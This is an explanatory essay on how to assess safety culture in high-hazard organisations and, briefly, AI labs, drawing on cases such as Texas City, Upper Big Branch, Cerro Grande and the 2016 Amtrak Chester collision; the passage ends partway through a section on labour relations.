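# Diagnosing safety culture in high-hazard organisations and AI labs

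## What safety culture means and how it is assessed

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost and schedule. Two plants with identical equipment and procedures can run very different risks if people at only one of them stop when a gauge looks wrong. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and regulators, accident investigators and companies now also use it in aviation, oil refining, mining and railways. Nobody can observe an assumption directly, so assessors have to infer a safety culture from observable indicators, such as overdue repairs or an unused reporting channel, and the inference can be wrong.

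### Origin and definitions

The term "safety culture" was introduced in 1986 by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. It appeared in the group's summary of an August meeting at which Soviet scientists presented their account of that year's Chernobyl reactor accident, but the summary did not define it. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at nuclear plants get "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers both the framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it.

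Because attitudes are intangible, the group proposed to test them through their tangible effects. It expected every organisation to reply that it already worked this way, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

By this definition, a plant that neglects safety has no safety culture, rather than a bad one. The advisory group used the term this way in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which describes a "general lack of safety culture" in Soviet nuclear power. Others use the term descriptively. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report on American air safety, defines safety culture at its core as the priority that an organisation assigns to safety, which can be high or low. The descriptive sense suits diagnosis better, since it lets an assessor ask how much weight safety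 gets before deciding whether that is enough. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal. The IAEA has since widened its own definition, and the 2016 wording, given in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), no longer mentions nuclear plants.

### Culture, climate and Schein's three levels

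Safety climate, which people often confuse with safety culture, is what employees say about the priority of safety at a given moment, usually in a survey. Climate can shift within weeks, for example after layoffs or a safety campaign, while the underlying habits stay the same. The National Academies committee warned that surveys show only the surface of culture at a single moment, and repeated an earlier panel's judgement that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". On this view, surveys are useful mainly for the conversations they start.

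The committee took its account of what lies under the surface from Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist who divided culture into three levels:

- Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as office layout, styles of communication, and whom managers reward or punish.
- Stated values (Schein called them espoused) are what the organisation professes in its mission statement, policies and public announcements.
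- Underlying assumptions are what members have come to take for granted about how the organisation gets through serious trouble. Members rarely put them into words.

Artefacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest. Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises assessors to look for places where conduct doesn't match stated values, and then to find out what drives the conduct.

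Pay is an obvious place to start when assessing safety culture. If managers' bonuses depend only on output, staff will conclude that output matters more than safety, even if the company puts up safety posters. The IAEA's advisers therefore wanted incentives at nuclear plants to depend on safety performance as well as output.

Massey Energy, an American coal company, is a real case of the same mismatch, although the evidence there concerns dismissals rather than bonuses. Its safety programme ranked safety first and production second, a slogan that appears with a question mark in the title of an archive file, the West Virginia and Regional History Center's *Massey Energy's Mine Safety Program* (2011). In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. KUNC's *Mine Disaster Probe Finds Intimidation, False Papers* (2011) reports federal investigators' findings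 that senior managers had threatened to fire supervisors who missed production goals and did not accept a lack of air underground as an excuse for not digging. The investigators also found that one foreman lost his job after he held up production for about an hour to fix the ventilation. A separate inquiry for the state of West Virginia described a culture "where deviation became the norm", according to PBS's *Report on W.Va. Mine Disaster Blames a Corporate Culture That Overlooked Safety* (2011).

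### Process safety and worker injuries

Many companies measure safety by their worker injury rate, which mostly reflects falls, cuts, burns and vehicle accidents. Preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions is a separate task, called process safety.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of federal investigators, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture and safety management at all five of its American refineries. The panel credited BP with a significant improvement in personal safety. But it found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, as Uchenna Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

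The accident began when operators starting up a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid flowed into a drum with an open stack. The drum overfilled too, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the release from the stack to a geyser. The vapour then ignited. The board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists faulty instruments, tired operators, written procedures that did not match actual practice, and earlier tower overfills. A broken level gauge usually injures nobody, so a refinery can lower its injury rate year after year, with better gloves and stricter driving rules, while the equipment that prevents explosions deteriorates.

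Counting explosions instead of injuries does not help much, because explosions are so rare. Suppose that one refinery has a 1 in 200 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1 in 20 chance. The probability of ten years without an explosion is 0.995^10, or about 95%, at the safer refinery and 0.95^10, or about 60%, at the more dangerous one. Ten years without an explosion therefore raises the odds that a refinery is the safer one by a factor of only 1.6, although the real difference in risk is tenfold. Baker's panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) likewise concluded that time without a process accident does not show that all is well and may breed complacency.

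Regulators can make the same mistake. The Chemical Safety Board criticised the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rare catastrophes. According to CBS News, OSHA's head of enforcement replied that the agency had worked hard to send its resources where they were needed. That may well be true, but an agency that chooses sites by injury rate will tend to pass over a refinery like Texas City.

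### Four sources of evidence

Assessors can use documents, interviews, observation and surveys. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, a guide for the neighbouring field of nuclear security, covers all four. Baker's panel also used all four, as Rodriguez et al. (2011) note in a study of the panel's influence on the chemical industry.

Documents include audits, budgets, maintenance records, minutes and incident reports. They are the best evidence of what an organisation knew, when it knew it, and what it spent on the problem. Some of the indicators that the IAEA's advisers suggested come directly from these records, including the number of pending work orders and how long safety systems were out of service. Documents cannot show whether anyone follows the written procedures, and people sometimes write documents with an inspector in mind. In *Massey's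 contempt*, an opinion column about the federal inquiry, Hightower recounts that the official hazard book at Upper Big Branch had the entry "none observed" a month before the explosion, while the company's internal records listed safety problems. The miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America (2011), included a chapter on the practice, "Two Sets of Books", in its own report.

Interviews bring out unwritten rules. KUNC reported that superiors told one of the men who died at Upper Big Branch that if he could not run coal, he should take his lunch bucket and go home, a remark unlikely to appear in a file. Interviewers can also follow up on answers and ask, as the IAEA's advisers proposed, whether people stick to the procedure when a quicker way is available. However, people who expect punishment for candour will give the approved answer, and even sincere people cannot report an assumption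 they have never noticed. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture often affects behaviour unconsciously.

Observation partly avoids both problems, because the assessor watches what people do. Useful settings include shift handovers, planning meetings, and any conversation in which a manager has to respond to a delay that somebody caused for safety reasons. But people behave differently in front of a visitor, and the most revealing moments, when safety and output conflict sharply, may not occur during a three-day visit.

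Of the four methods, only surveys can reach the whole workforce, and they allow comparison between departments and between years. But they take skill to design and interpret, and they measure climate rather than culture, only among those who reply. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own staff, 30% responded in 2022 and 37% in 2023, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the nuclear regulator, according to the National Academies. Officials concluded from the 2023 results that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. They may be right, but employees who fear retribution may also avoid the survey, and the results cannot show how many of the 63% who did not respond stayed silent for that reason.

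Each method fails in a different way, so disagreements between their results deserve the most attention. If a survey score is high while the repair backlog is growing, for example, assessors need to find out why, which is Schein's procedure in practice.

There is no agreed method for combining the evidence. For *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, Svensson (2010) interviewed 13 inspectors at a European civil aviation authority and found that they had no single standard method. They used the idea of safety culture mainly to explore the informal side of an organisation and see whether real work matched the formal description, and they did not score it as a separate item. Svensson's literature review found an underlying disagreement about whether culture can be readily measured. Some authors offer checklists, which assume that it can, while others, including Schein,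 think it is too complex and changeable for an outsider to assess so easily. This is a master's thesis about one authority, so it cannot show how inspectors work in general, but it suggests that two competent inspectors could visit the same airline and reach different verdicts. Researchers have tried to give assessors a sounder basis for their judgements, most prominently with high-reliability theory, which bases its list of what to look for on hazardous organisations that have far fewer serious accidents than expected.

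### Diagnosis before and after an accident

An investigator has great advantages after an accident, because the harm is known, the public wants answers, and the records are hard to withhold. For the Texas City inquiry, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's team interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. An assessor at a refinery that is running normally will rarely get even a small part of that evidence.

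Hindsight also distorts the investigator's judgement. Every shortcut that preceded the explosion now looks like a cause, and the inquiry leaves out other plants where people took the same shortcuts without an explosion. Texas City had several warnings that now look damning. The Board's report describes a 2002 study that pointed to an impending major incident, a critical survey of the workforce, and a key risk for 2005 that read "Texas City kills someone". We can't tell how well such warnings predict an explosion without knowing how many other refineries had similar documents and never exploded.

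Findings after an accident can also change. The IAEA's advisory group based its 1986 report on the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators almost entirely. In 1992 the group withdrew part of its findings. It had reported, for example, that the operators broke a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such ban had existed. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, but with the chief engineer's approval. The revised report put more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise reactivity as they entered the core. Engineers had discovered that fault at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

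The group kept its verdict of deficient safety culture despite all this, and extended it to the designers and regulators. That may be correct, since the term is supposed to cover behaviour such as ignoring a known design fault. But a diagnosis is difficult to refute if investigators keep it after dropping several of the facts behind it, and readers of accident reports should ask what evidence would have led the investigators to call the culture sound. Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer also criticised the revised account, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that it was still wrong about the behaviour of the cooling water.

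Before an accident, by contrast, the assessor has no outcome to reason back from, must judge which of dozens of small defects matter, and depends on the organisation's goodwill for access. A correct warning and a false alarm look the same until something happens. But the assessor can watch people at work rather than reconstruct what they did, and there is still time to act on the findings. Baker's panel did largely this kind of assessment. Although an explosion prompted its work, the panel examined how five refineries managed safety and had no mandate to determine the explosion's root causes.

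The same question now arises for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that these companies should have to show that their systems are safe before developing or deploying them, with safety culture as part of the evidence. It is unclear whether indicators from reactors and refineries can measure safety culture in AI labs, where safety teams and commercial teams may want different things.

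## High-reliability organisations: what to look for and how good the theory is

High-reliability theory comes from a research project that began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin wanted to know how some organisations run hazardous operations every day with so few serious accidents. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

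### The Berkeley field studies

The Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. They watched people at work on ordinary days, whereas accident investigators work backwards from a disaster. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits this fieldwork with reinvigorating research on high-risk organisations.

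Roberts called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically many times but did not. She and her colleagues judged reliability by rates, such as collisions per aircraft movement or power cuts per hour of service, so an organisation could have some accidents and still qualify.

The researchers found a strict chain of command on the aircraft carriers, but it loosened when necessary. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land, and a senior officer called the air boss oversaw them. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the features that La Porte and Roberts considered typical of high-reliability organisations (HROs): technical expertise, stable technical processes, a high priority for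 safety, attention to problems and a habit of learning.

### The five processes, and how to spot an imitation

Most of those features describe what an organisation has. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published a paper on what its people do from moment to moment to stop small errors growing into large ones. Sutcliffe told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that she and Weick had begun to think high reliability applied more widely than people had assumed. The paper names five processes, which many assessors now use as a checklist.

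Organisations may be tempted to imitate a checklist, so a case where the processes broke down is also useful. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) describes one, the Cerro Grande fire. In May 2000 a crew at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. The fire escaped, forced 18,000 people to leave their homes and did $1 billion of damage in and around Los Alamos.

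The first process, preoccupation with failure, means treating any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, describes a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded all aircraft. The commendation showed the rest of the crew that reporting was worth the lost flying time. An organisation that only imitates this process collects bad news and carries on as before. In the two weeks before the Cerro Grande burn, four planned fires near Bandelier had escaped, and neighbouring agencies were nervous, but the burn went ahead. Reports can also lose content as they move up the organisation. *The use of mindful safety practices at Norwegian petroleum installations* (Skjerve, 2008) says that Norway's petroleum regulator asked offshore workers whether accident reports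 often got "touched up", which is a good question for any assessor to ask.

People in HROs are also reluctant to simplify. They distrust the first tidy explanation and bring in people who are likely to disagree with it. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a short Finnish training text, describes how staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California remind themselves that they haven't experienced or worked out every way the plant could fail.

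The planners at Cerro Grande assessed the difficulty of the burn but underestimated it because they used the wrong scale. The burn boss, who ran the operation on the ground, scored each element 1, 2 or 3, following a scale posted online by mistake. The correct scores were 1, 3 and 5. His total indicated low to moderate complexity, while the correct scale would have indicated moderate to high, which called for more firefighters and a differently qualified leader. Nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error, and nobody revised the ratings on the day of the burn. The crew lit a one-acre test fire first, but Weick and Sutcliffe point out that it is hard to see reasons to stop when twenty people are standing around ready to start. An assessor who finds a completed risk form should therefore ask when new information last changed a rating.

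Sensitivity to operations is close attention to what is happening at the front line now. On Norwegian oil platforms, one worker may act as "Hawk's eye", watching for dangers that colleagues absorbed in a job may miss. Skjerve analysed two surveys of offshore staff, with 2,928 and 7,207 respondents, to see what makes people willing to use such practices. The results suggested that managers would do best to work on the local team and its surroundings, rather than on individuals or the whole installation. This evidence is modest, because only about half of the staff replied and they were describing their own conduct, but it gives an assessor a reason to visit several teams.

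An organisation can imitate this with a plan that managers follow closely but the front line cannot use. The Cerro Grande burn plan listed reserve crews. When the burn boss requested one, the dispatcher asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire. He said he was trying to prevent one, and the dispatcher refused to release a crew until he declared an escape.

Commitment to resilience is the capacity to contain errors and recover from them. Signs of it include rehearsals of bad scenarios, broad training and spare staff. Long hours can look like resilience from outside because the work still gets done. By the time relief reached Cerro Grande late on Friday morning, the remaining firefighters had been working for close to thirty hours and had spent part of Thursday carrying equipment up a 90-minute climb. This kept the work going for a while, but it used up their capacity to handle further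 problems. If a team meets every deadline only by working through the night, an assessor should treat that as a lack of spare capacity.

The fifth process is deference to expertise, which was called "underspecification of structures" in 1999 and which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The standard example is the carrier sailor who aborts a landing. At Cerro Grande, by contrast, the burn boss asked for a fresh crew at three in the morning, and the dispatcher said the request had to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

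In a subtler imitation, an organisation reveres its experts. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took over on the Friday. He made good decisions, but many had no effect. Weick and Sutcliffe also raise the remote possibility that others watched the fire less carefully because they trusted him to notice anything wrong. So an assessor should check what happened after the expert spoke, and whether junior staff still contradict the expert.

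### The American nuclear regulator's list

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a list of its own. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit themselves to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC's *Outreach and Education Materials* name nine traits of a positive safety culture, which overlap with the five processes only in part. A rough comparison looks like this:

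| HRO process | Closest NRC traits | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Problem identification and resolution; environment for raising concerns | The NRC also expects prompt correction |
| Reluctance to simplify | Questioning attitude | Little |
| Sensitivity to operations | Work processes; effective safety communication | The NRC stresses planning and control, Weick and Sutcliffe stress awareness |
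| Commitment to resilience | Continuous learning | The NRC has no separate trait for recovery |
| Deference to expertise | None | The NRC has no trait about decisions moving to experts |
| None | Leadership safety values and actions; personal accountability; respectful work environment | The five processes leave leaders' choices in the background |

The last row matters most. The traits in the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* emphasise safety particularly when it conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The five processes are mostly about attention, so a company could be very good at noticing trouble and still knowingly carry on. The NRC's list includes what leaders decide, which makes it the better starting point for diagnosing production pressure. The five processes are more specific about whether an organisation would notice a slowly developing problem.

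The NRC says that its list is not complete and that the statement is not a regulation. Companies have to work out for themselves how to apply it, and they cannot pass or fail it as they might an equipment test.

### Perrow's rival theory and Sagan's test

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had reached a much gloomier conclusion before most of the Berkeley work appeared. In 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable, not because they were frequent.

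His argument rests on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in sequences nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine in a way no procedure covers, and the operators will lack the understanding and time to stop it. Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

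Backup equipment illustrates Perrow's point. If a seal fails once in 1,000 uses and a second seal fails independently at the same rate, both fail together once in a million uses. But if half of the first seal's failures also make the second fail, both fail about once in 2,000 uses, and engineers who assumed the seals were independent have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 500. They may also take risks that they would have refused with a single seal. Leveson and colleagues, who reject much of Perrow's theory, accept this part of it.

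Leveson and colleagues object to Perrow's predictions. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks relatively low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs, so a whole industry cannot have a single score. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

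Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons. This was a demanding test for high-reliability theory because the military had strong reasons to prevent an accident, and Sagan found a long series of alarming near misses. Leveson and colleagues group him with Perrow and cite his point that backups can add complexity that causes them to fail. But they also think his evidence can be read in two ways, because a near miss may show either good luck or effective defences.

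The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is weak evidence that nuclear weapons are handled reliably, just as ten years without an explosion is weak evidence that a refinery is safe. Even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 in 50 each year, there would be a 30% chance of going sixty years without one (0.98^60). Aircraft carrier landings, however, are frequent enough for a good record to be real evidence of reliability.

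An assessor can use both theories. Perrow's warning that culture has limits holds despite the faults in his chart, so a favourable report on an organisation's habits should include a separate judgement of its technology.

### Objections to the high-reliability research

The boundaries of the category are unclear, a problem the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has also raised. Weick and Sutcliffe include hospital emergency departments, wildland firefighting crews and accident investigation teams, yet their main example of how not to manage the unexpected is a wildland fire. They could reply that only the better crews count, and they do say that outcomes interest them less than practices. But researchers first studied these practices because the organisations using them had good safety records. Without those records, someone has to show by other means that the practices work.

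Even with a clear category, the method has a problem that Leveson and colleagues call selecting on the dependent variable. The researchers picked organisations with good records and described what they had in common, so organisations with the same habits but bad records would never have entered the sample. Cerro Grande adds a failure, but the authors analysed it knowing how it ended, which creates the same hindsight problems as in accident reports. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the habits of similar organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents, then compare the outcomes.

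Stable technology may also explain part of the success. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carrier aviation has had only a few major changes in about 75 years, and American air traffic control had worked essentially the same way for three decades when Leveson and colleagues wrote. Most companies have to change their products and processes to compete, so they cannot build up that kind of knowledge.

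Weick and Sutcliffe instead describe HROs as places where people understand their own systems incompletely and learn to expect surprises. If they are right, the five processes matter most where the technology is new. This reply is reasonable in principle, but the original field studies cannot support it if the people in them already understood their technology almost completely.

The Berkeley sites could also put safety first unusually easily. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm to its mission. In wartime it may not have that choice. Leveson and colleagues found that only one programme had clearly given safety total priority. This was SUBSAFE, which protects US Navy submarines from flooding. It had run for 45 years without a submarine being lost through a hull failure. But the programme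 is narrow, it has no competitors, and a flooded submarine can't carry out its mission, so safety and the mission rarely conflict.

Two further objections affect what an assessor looks for. The first is that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, they produced a false signal, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had worked. Interviews within each team might have found only careful people, so an assessor needs to ask who was responsible for the connections between teams.

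Letting front-line staff stop work also has limits as a safeguard. A sailor who aborts a carrier landing almost always makes things safer, because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, though, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards an aircraft that is taking off. Leveson and colleagues accept that pilots need this freedom, but say it protects people only if the runways and procedures are designed around it. An assessor should therefore find out whether stopping leads to a safe state before crediting an organisation for letting anyone stop work.

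The defenders' best answer to Perrow is that good habits change the conditions he feared. The Field Guide reports the 1999 paper's argument that mindful staff understand more of a complex system and can loosen its coupling by interrupting events. That seems plausible for a control room where people have a few minutes to act, but it is less persuasive for a fault that spreads in seconds. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing*, a critique from within communication research, accepts that high-reliability research identifies useful patterns of communication but argues that it simplifies the processes that undermine its own advice.

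### What happened in hospitals

Researchers could avoid some of these objections by studying hospitals. There are many hospitals, they harm patients often enough for researchers to count the cases, and many adopted HRO principles deliberately, so researchers could in theory see what changed afterwards.

A comparison of this kind needs a measure of the habits themselves. In 2007, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published the Safety Organizing Scale, which measures safety culture in hospital nursing units through behaviour. Measuring at the level of the unit makes sense, given Skjerve's evidence that the local team matters. Such a scale can rank wards by what nurses report doing, but it does not by itself show that raising a ward's score would make patients safer, since a well-staffed ward might have both better habits and fewer accidents.

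The most striking claim about outcomes comes from a single programme, where serious safety events reportedly fell to zero over nine years after a set of organisational changes. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online essay that looks for lessons for AI developers, relays the report. An event counted as serious if a departure from the standard of care reached a patient and did more than minor or minimal temporary harm. The essay's author found the result hard to believe and wondered whether staff had met the target by changing how they classified events.

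That doubt is reasonable. The count depended on staff submitting reports and on specialists deciding which ones to investigate. Doctors had no formal training in the reporting system and mostly told nurses, who entered the events for them. The evidence is also a before-and-after comparison from one programme, so we cannot separate the programme's effect from everything else that changed in nine years.

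Reported errors are an awkward measure of safety. The 1999 paper cites a study by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. Reports should therefore rise at first if an HRO programme works as intended, and would fall if it frightened staff into silence. Hospital evidence would be much stronger if it used harms that people outside the ward can count, such as deaths or repeat operations, and compared them with those at similar hospitals that had no programme.

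### Using the theory in an assessment

For an assessor, then, the theory is most useful as a source of questions about particular events. These can usually be checked against records or a second witness:

- When did someone last stop or delay work for a safety reason, what did it cost, and how did managers treat that person afterwards?
- What happened to one reported fault, from the first report to the repair?
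- When did new information last make a risk rating worse, and did the plan change?
- Who can release extra people or money at three in the morning without waking a superior?
- Which hazards fall between two teams, and who is responsible for them?

Researchers have not established a pass mark for any of these questions. The number of near-miss reports or stopped jobs to expect in a safe organisation would depend on the hazard, the technology and the size of the workforce. If reports at a plant rise from 100 to 200 in a year, the equipment may be getting worse or the staff may be more candid. Maintenance records can help show which. If breakdowns are steady and the new reports mostly describe minor faults that used to go unmentioned, greater candour is the more likely explanation.

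## Diagnosing culture after an accident: the Amtrak derailment at Chester

On 3 April 2016, a train run by Amtrak, the American national passenger railway, hit a backhoe on its track near Chester, Pennsylvania. The collision killed two track workers, injured 39 other people and derailed the locomotive's front wheels. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, adopted its report, *Amtrak Train Collision with Maintenance-of-Way Equipment*, in November 2017. The investigators started from mistakes at one work site and ended with a finding about the whole company. The case is useful because the evidence for the mistakes is very good, but the company-wide finding is more open to dispute.

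### The shift change

Amtrak had closed track 2 for 55 hours so that a crew could clean the stone bed under the rails with a vacuum machine. The three other tracks stayed open. Whenever the crew needed to put equipment on one of them, the foreman had to ask the dispatcher for "foul time", a period in which the dispatcher keeps trains off that track. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Obstruction Collision of Amtrak Train 89*, the report of the federal railway safety regulator (FRA), gives the sequence almost to the minute:

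- 7:24 a.m. The day foreman phones the dispatcher and gets authority over track 2. When the dispatcher asks about foul time on the other tracks, he answers, "I need to check first".
- 7:27 a.m. The night foreman phones and gives back his foul time on tracks 1, 3 and 4, although the backhoe is still on track 3. He says that the day foreman is going to "pick them up".
- 7:32 a.m. Train 89 leaves Philadelphia.
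- 7:49 a.m. The driver sees the backhoe and brakes 450 feet away from it. Three seconds later the train hits it at about 100 mph.
- 7:51 a.m. The day foreman phones the dispatcher and asks whether the night foreman still has foul time.

The dispatcher had expected the day foreman to call for new foul time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chester train crash files released today*, but the call never came. The signals gave no warning either. The signalling system detects a train when its steel wheels connect the two rails electrically, and the backhoe's rubber tyres did not make that connection.

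The foremen gave investigators different accounts of the handover. ProgramBusiness' *NTSB Records Show Poor Communication May Have Led to Amtrak Accident* reports that the day foreman said he had assumed all three tracks were still protected, because he had heard nothing on the radio. His call at 7:51 supports him, since he asked the question within two minutes of the crash and had little time to invent a story. He would not have heard the release, because the night foreman had used his mobile phone and the rest of the crew could not listen in. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the night foreman used the phone because of radio interference.

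The two foremen gave conflicting accounts, but in both, one gave up the protection before the other had replaced it, so investigators did not have to decide who was right. The board concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if the foremen had called the dispatcher together.

### Evidence for the immediate failures

Amtrak's rules required other safeguards besides foul time. The most important here was a supplemental shunting device, or shunt, which a worker fixes across the rails so that the signals react as if a train were there. The FRA matched each failure to a record or an interview and to a rule:

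| Failure | Evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The night foreman released track 3 with the backhoe on it | Timed calls to the dispatcher; video from the locomotive | Federal rule on working limits |
| Neither foreman fitted a shunt | Both ticked "no" on the safety briefing sheet | Amtrak Special Instruction 140-S2 |
| Neither put up whistle boards, the signs that tell drivers to sound the horn | Both ticked "no" on the sheet | Amtrak's track worker protection manual |
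| The day foreman gave no proper safety briefing | His own interview; some workers had signed the sheet without a briefing | Federal rule on job briefings |
| The night foreman released the tracks by phone | Record of the call | Amtrak Special Instruction 716-S2 |

The day foreman said that his briefing was preliminary and that a proper one would follow. That may be true, but the crew was already working beside an open track.

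The briefing sheets are the most revealing documents in the file. The two foremen recorded on them that they had no shunts in place, and work continued. A foreman who wanted to hide a shortcut would have ticked "yes". These two may have stopped thinking of the missing shunts as a problem, or they may have believed that they didn't need any. The FRA found that Amtrak had stated in its 2015 training slides that shunts were unnecessary on this kind of track, although the special instruction required them. Amtrak had also removed pages about shunts from its training material. The NTSB added a simpler reason, that the foreman had no shunts to fit.

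The missing shunt could be the result of a careless foreman, contradictory instructions or a company that didn't supply the equipment. Only the last two would be evidence about Amtrak as a whole.

The board's finding that the accident "would not have occurred" with shunts in place seems too confident. David Schanoes, a columnist with a career in railway operations, argues in *Culture wars, Part 3* that the night foreman would have removed his shunt when he gave back the track, expecting the day foreman to fit another. This is plausible, but the night foreman left a backhoe on track 3 and might have left a shunt there too. The locomotive had automatic speed control that responded to the signals, so a shunt left in place could have slowed the train.

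### From the work site to the company

Two careless foremen could have made most of these mistakes even at a company that took safety very seriously. The board's case for looking further began with the number of failures and the variety of people involved. Investigators counted more than two dozen unsafe conditions, and ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reports that 20 of them were active failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported from the hearing that board member Earl Weener could not recall another accident with so many opportunities to prevent it. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, stressed that not all of the unsafe conditions came from front-line workers breaking rules, according to Fox Business' *NTSB criticizes Amtrak 'weak safety culture' after fatal crash*.

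Investigators then asked why nobody had corrected these conditions. They found a supervisor who was lax about the rules, no safety plan specific to the site, and a reporting system that did not bring problems to managers' attention. The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the unprotected track, the missing shunts and the poor handover. It said that "inconsistent views of safety and safety management throughout Amtrak's corporate structure" had allowed these failures and led to a deficient safety programme. The board attributed the programme's deficiencies partly to poor collaboration with the unions and a failure to put safety first.

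Sumwalt said that investigators had found a culture of fear alongside "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a known departure from standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Schanoes rejects much of the board's verdict but agrees with this part of it. In *Culture wars, Part 1*, he writes that when workers break rules in this way, the violations will be close to regular practice, even though the accident may be unique.

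The FRA investigated the same accident and did not mention culture in its statement of the cause. It gave the primary cause as a backhoe on track 3 without the protection that federal rules required, and listed other rule violations as contributing factors. Its figures for speed and injuries differ slightly from the NTSB's. The two agencies mostly agree about what happened on the track, but they disagree about how far back to trace the causes. The FRA enforces rules and so looks for violations, whereas the NTSB looks for changes to recommend, which encourages it to look higher up in the organisation.

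Three indicators carry most of the weight in the step from the work site to the company. Each also has an innocent explanation.

### Inconsistent views of safety

CBS News reported that workers told investigators Amtrak cared more about running on time than about safety, despite the big red "think safety" signs in staff lounges. Schein would have recognised this as a conflict between stated values and conduct. The written rules were also inconsistent, and Sumwalt thought Amtrak's "clumsy" procedures encouraged workarounds.

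But contradictory rules can come from bad editing. The FRA traced the confusion about shunts mainly to Amtrak's decision to move the rules from the protection manual to the timetable's special instructions, a mistake a company can make without valuing punctuality over safety. Workers in many companies also suspect that managers care mostly about the schedule, and an executive will describe safety in more general terms than a foreman even if both give it the same weight.

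An investigator could separate these explanations by finding out whether managers knew about the shortage of shunts and how they responded. If foremen had asked for shunts and managers had ignored the requests, the problem was one of priorities. If nobody above the foremen knew about the shortage, the problem was communication. Records of train delays might also show whether managers criticised foremen who held up trains, and whether dispatchers refused foul time at busy hours.

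### Adversarial labour relations

The board blamed both Amtrak and its unions for their poor relations. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the board criticised them for making safety routines negotiable in contract talks. An editorial in the newspaper called the relationship "toxic".

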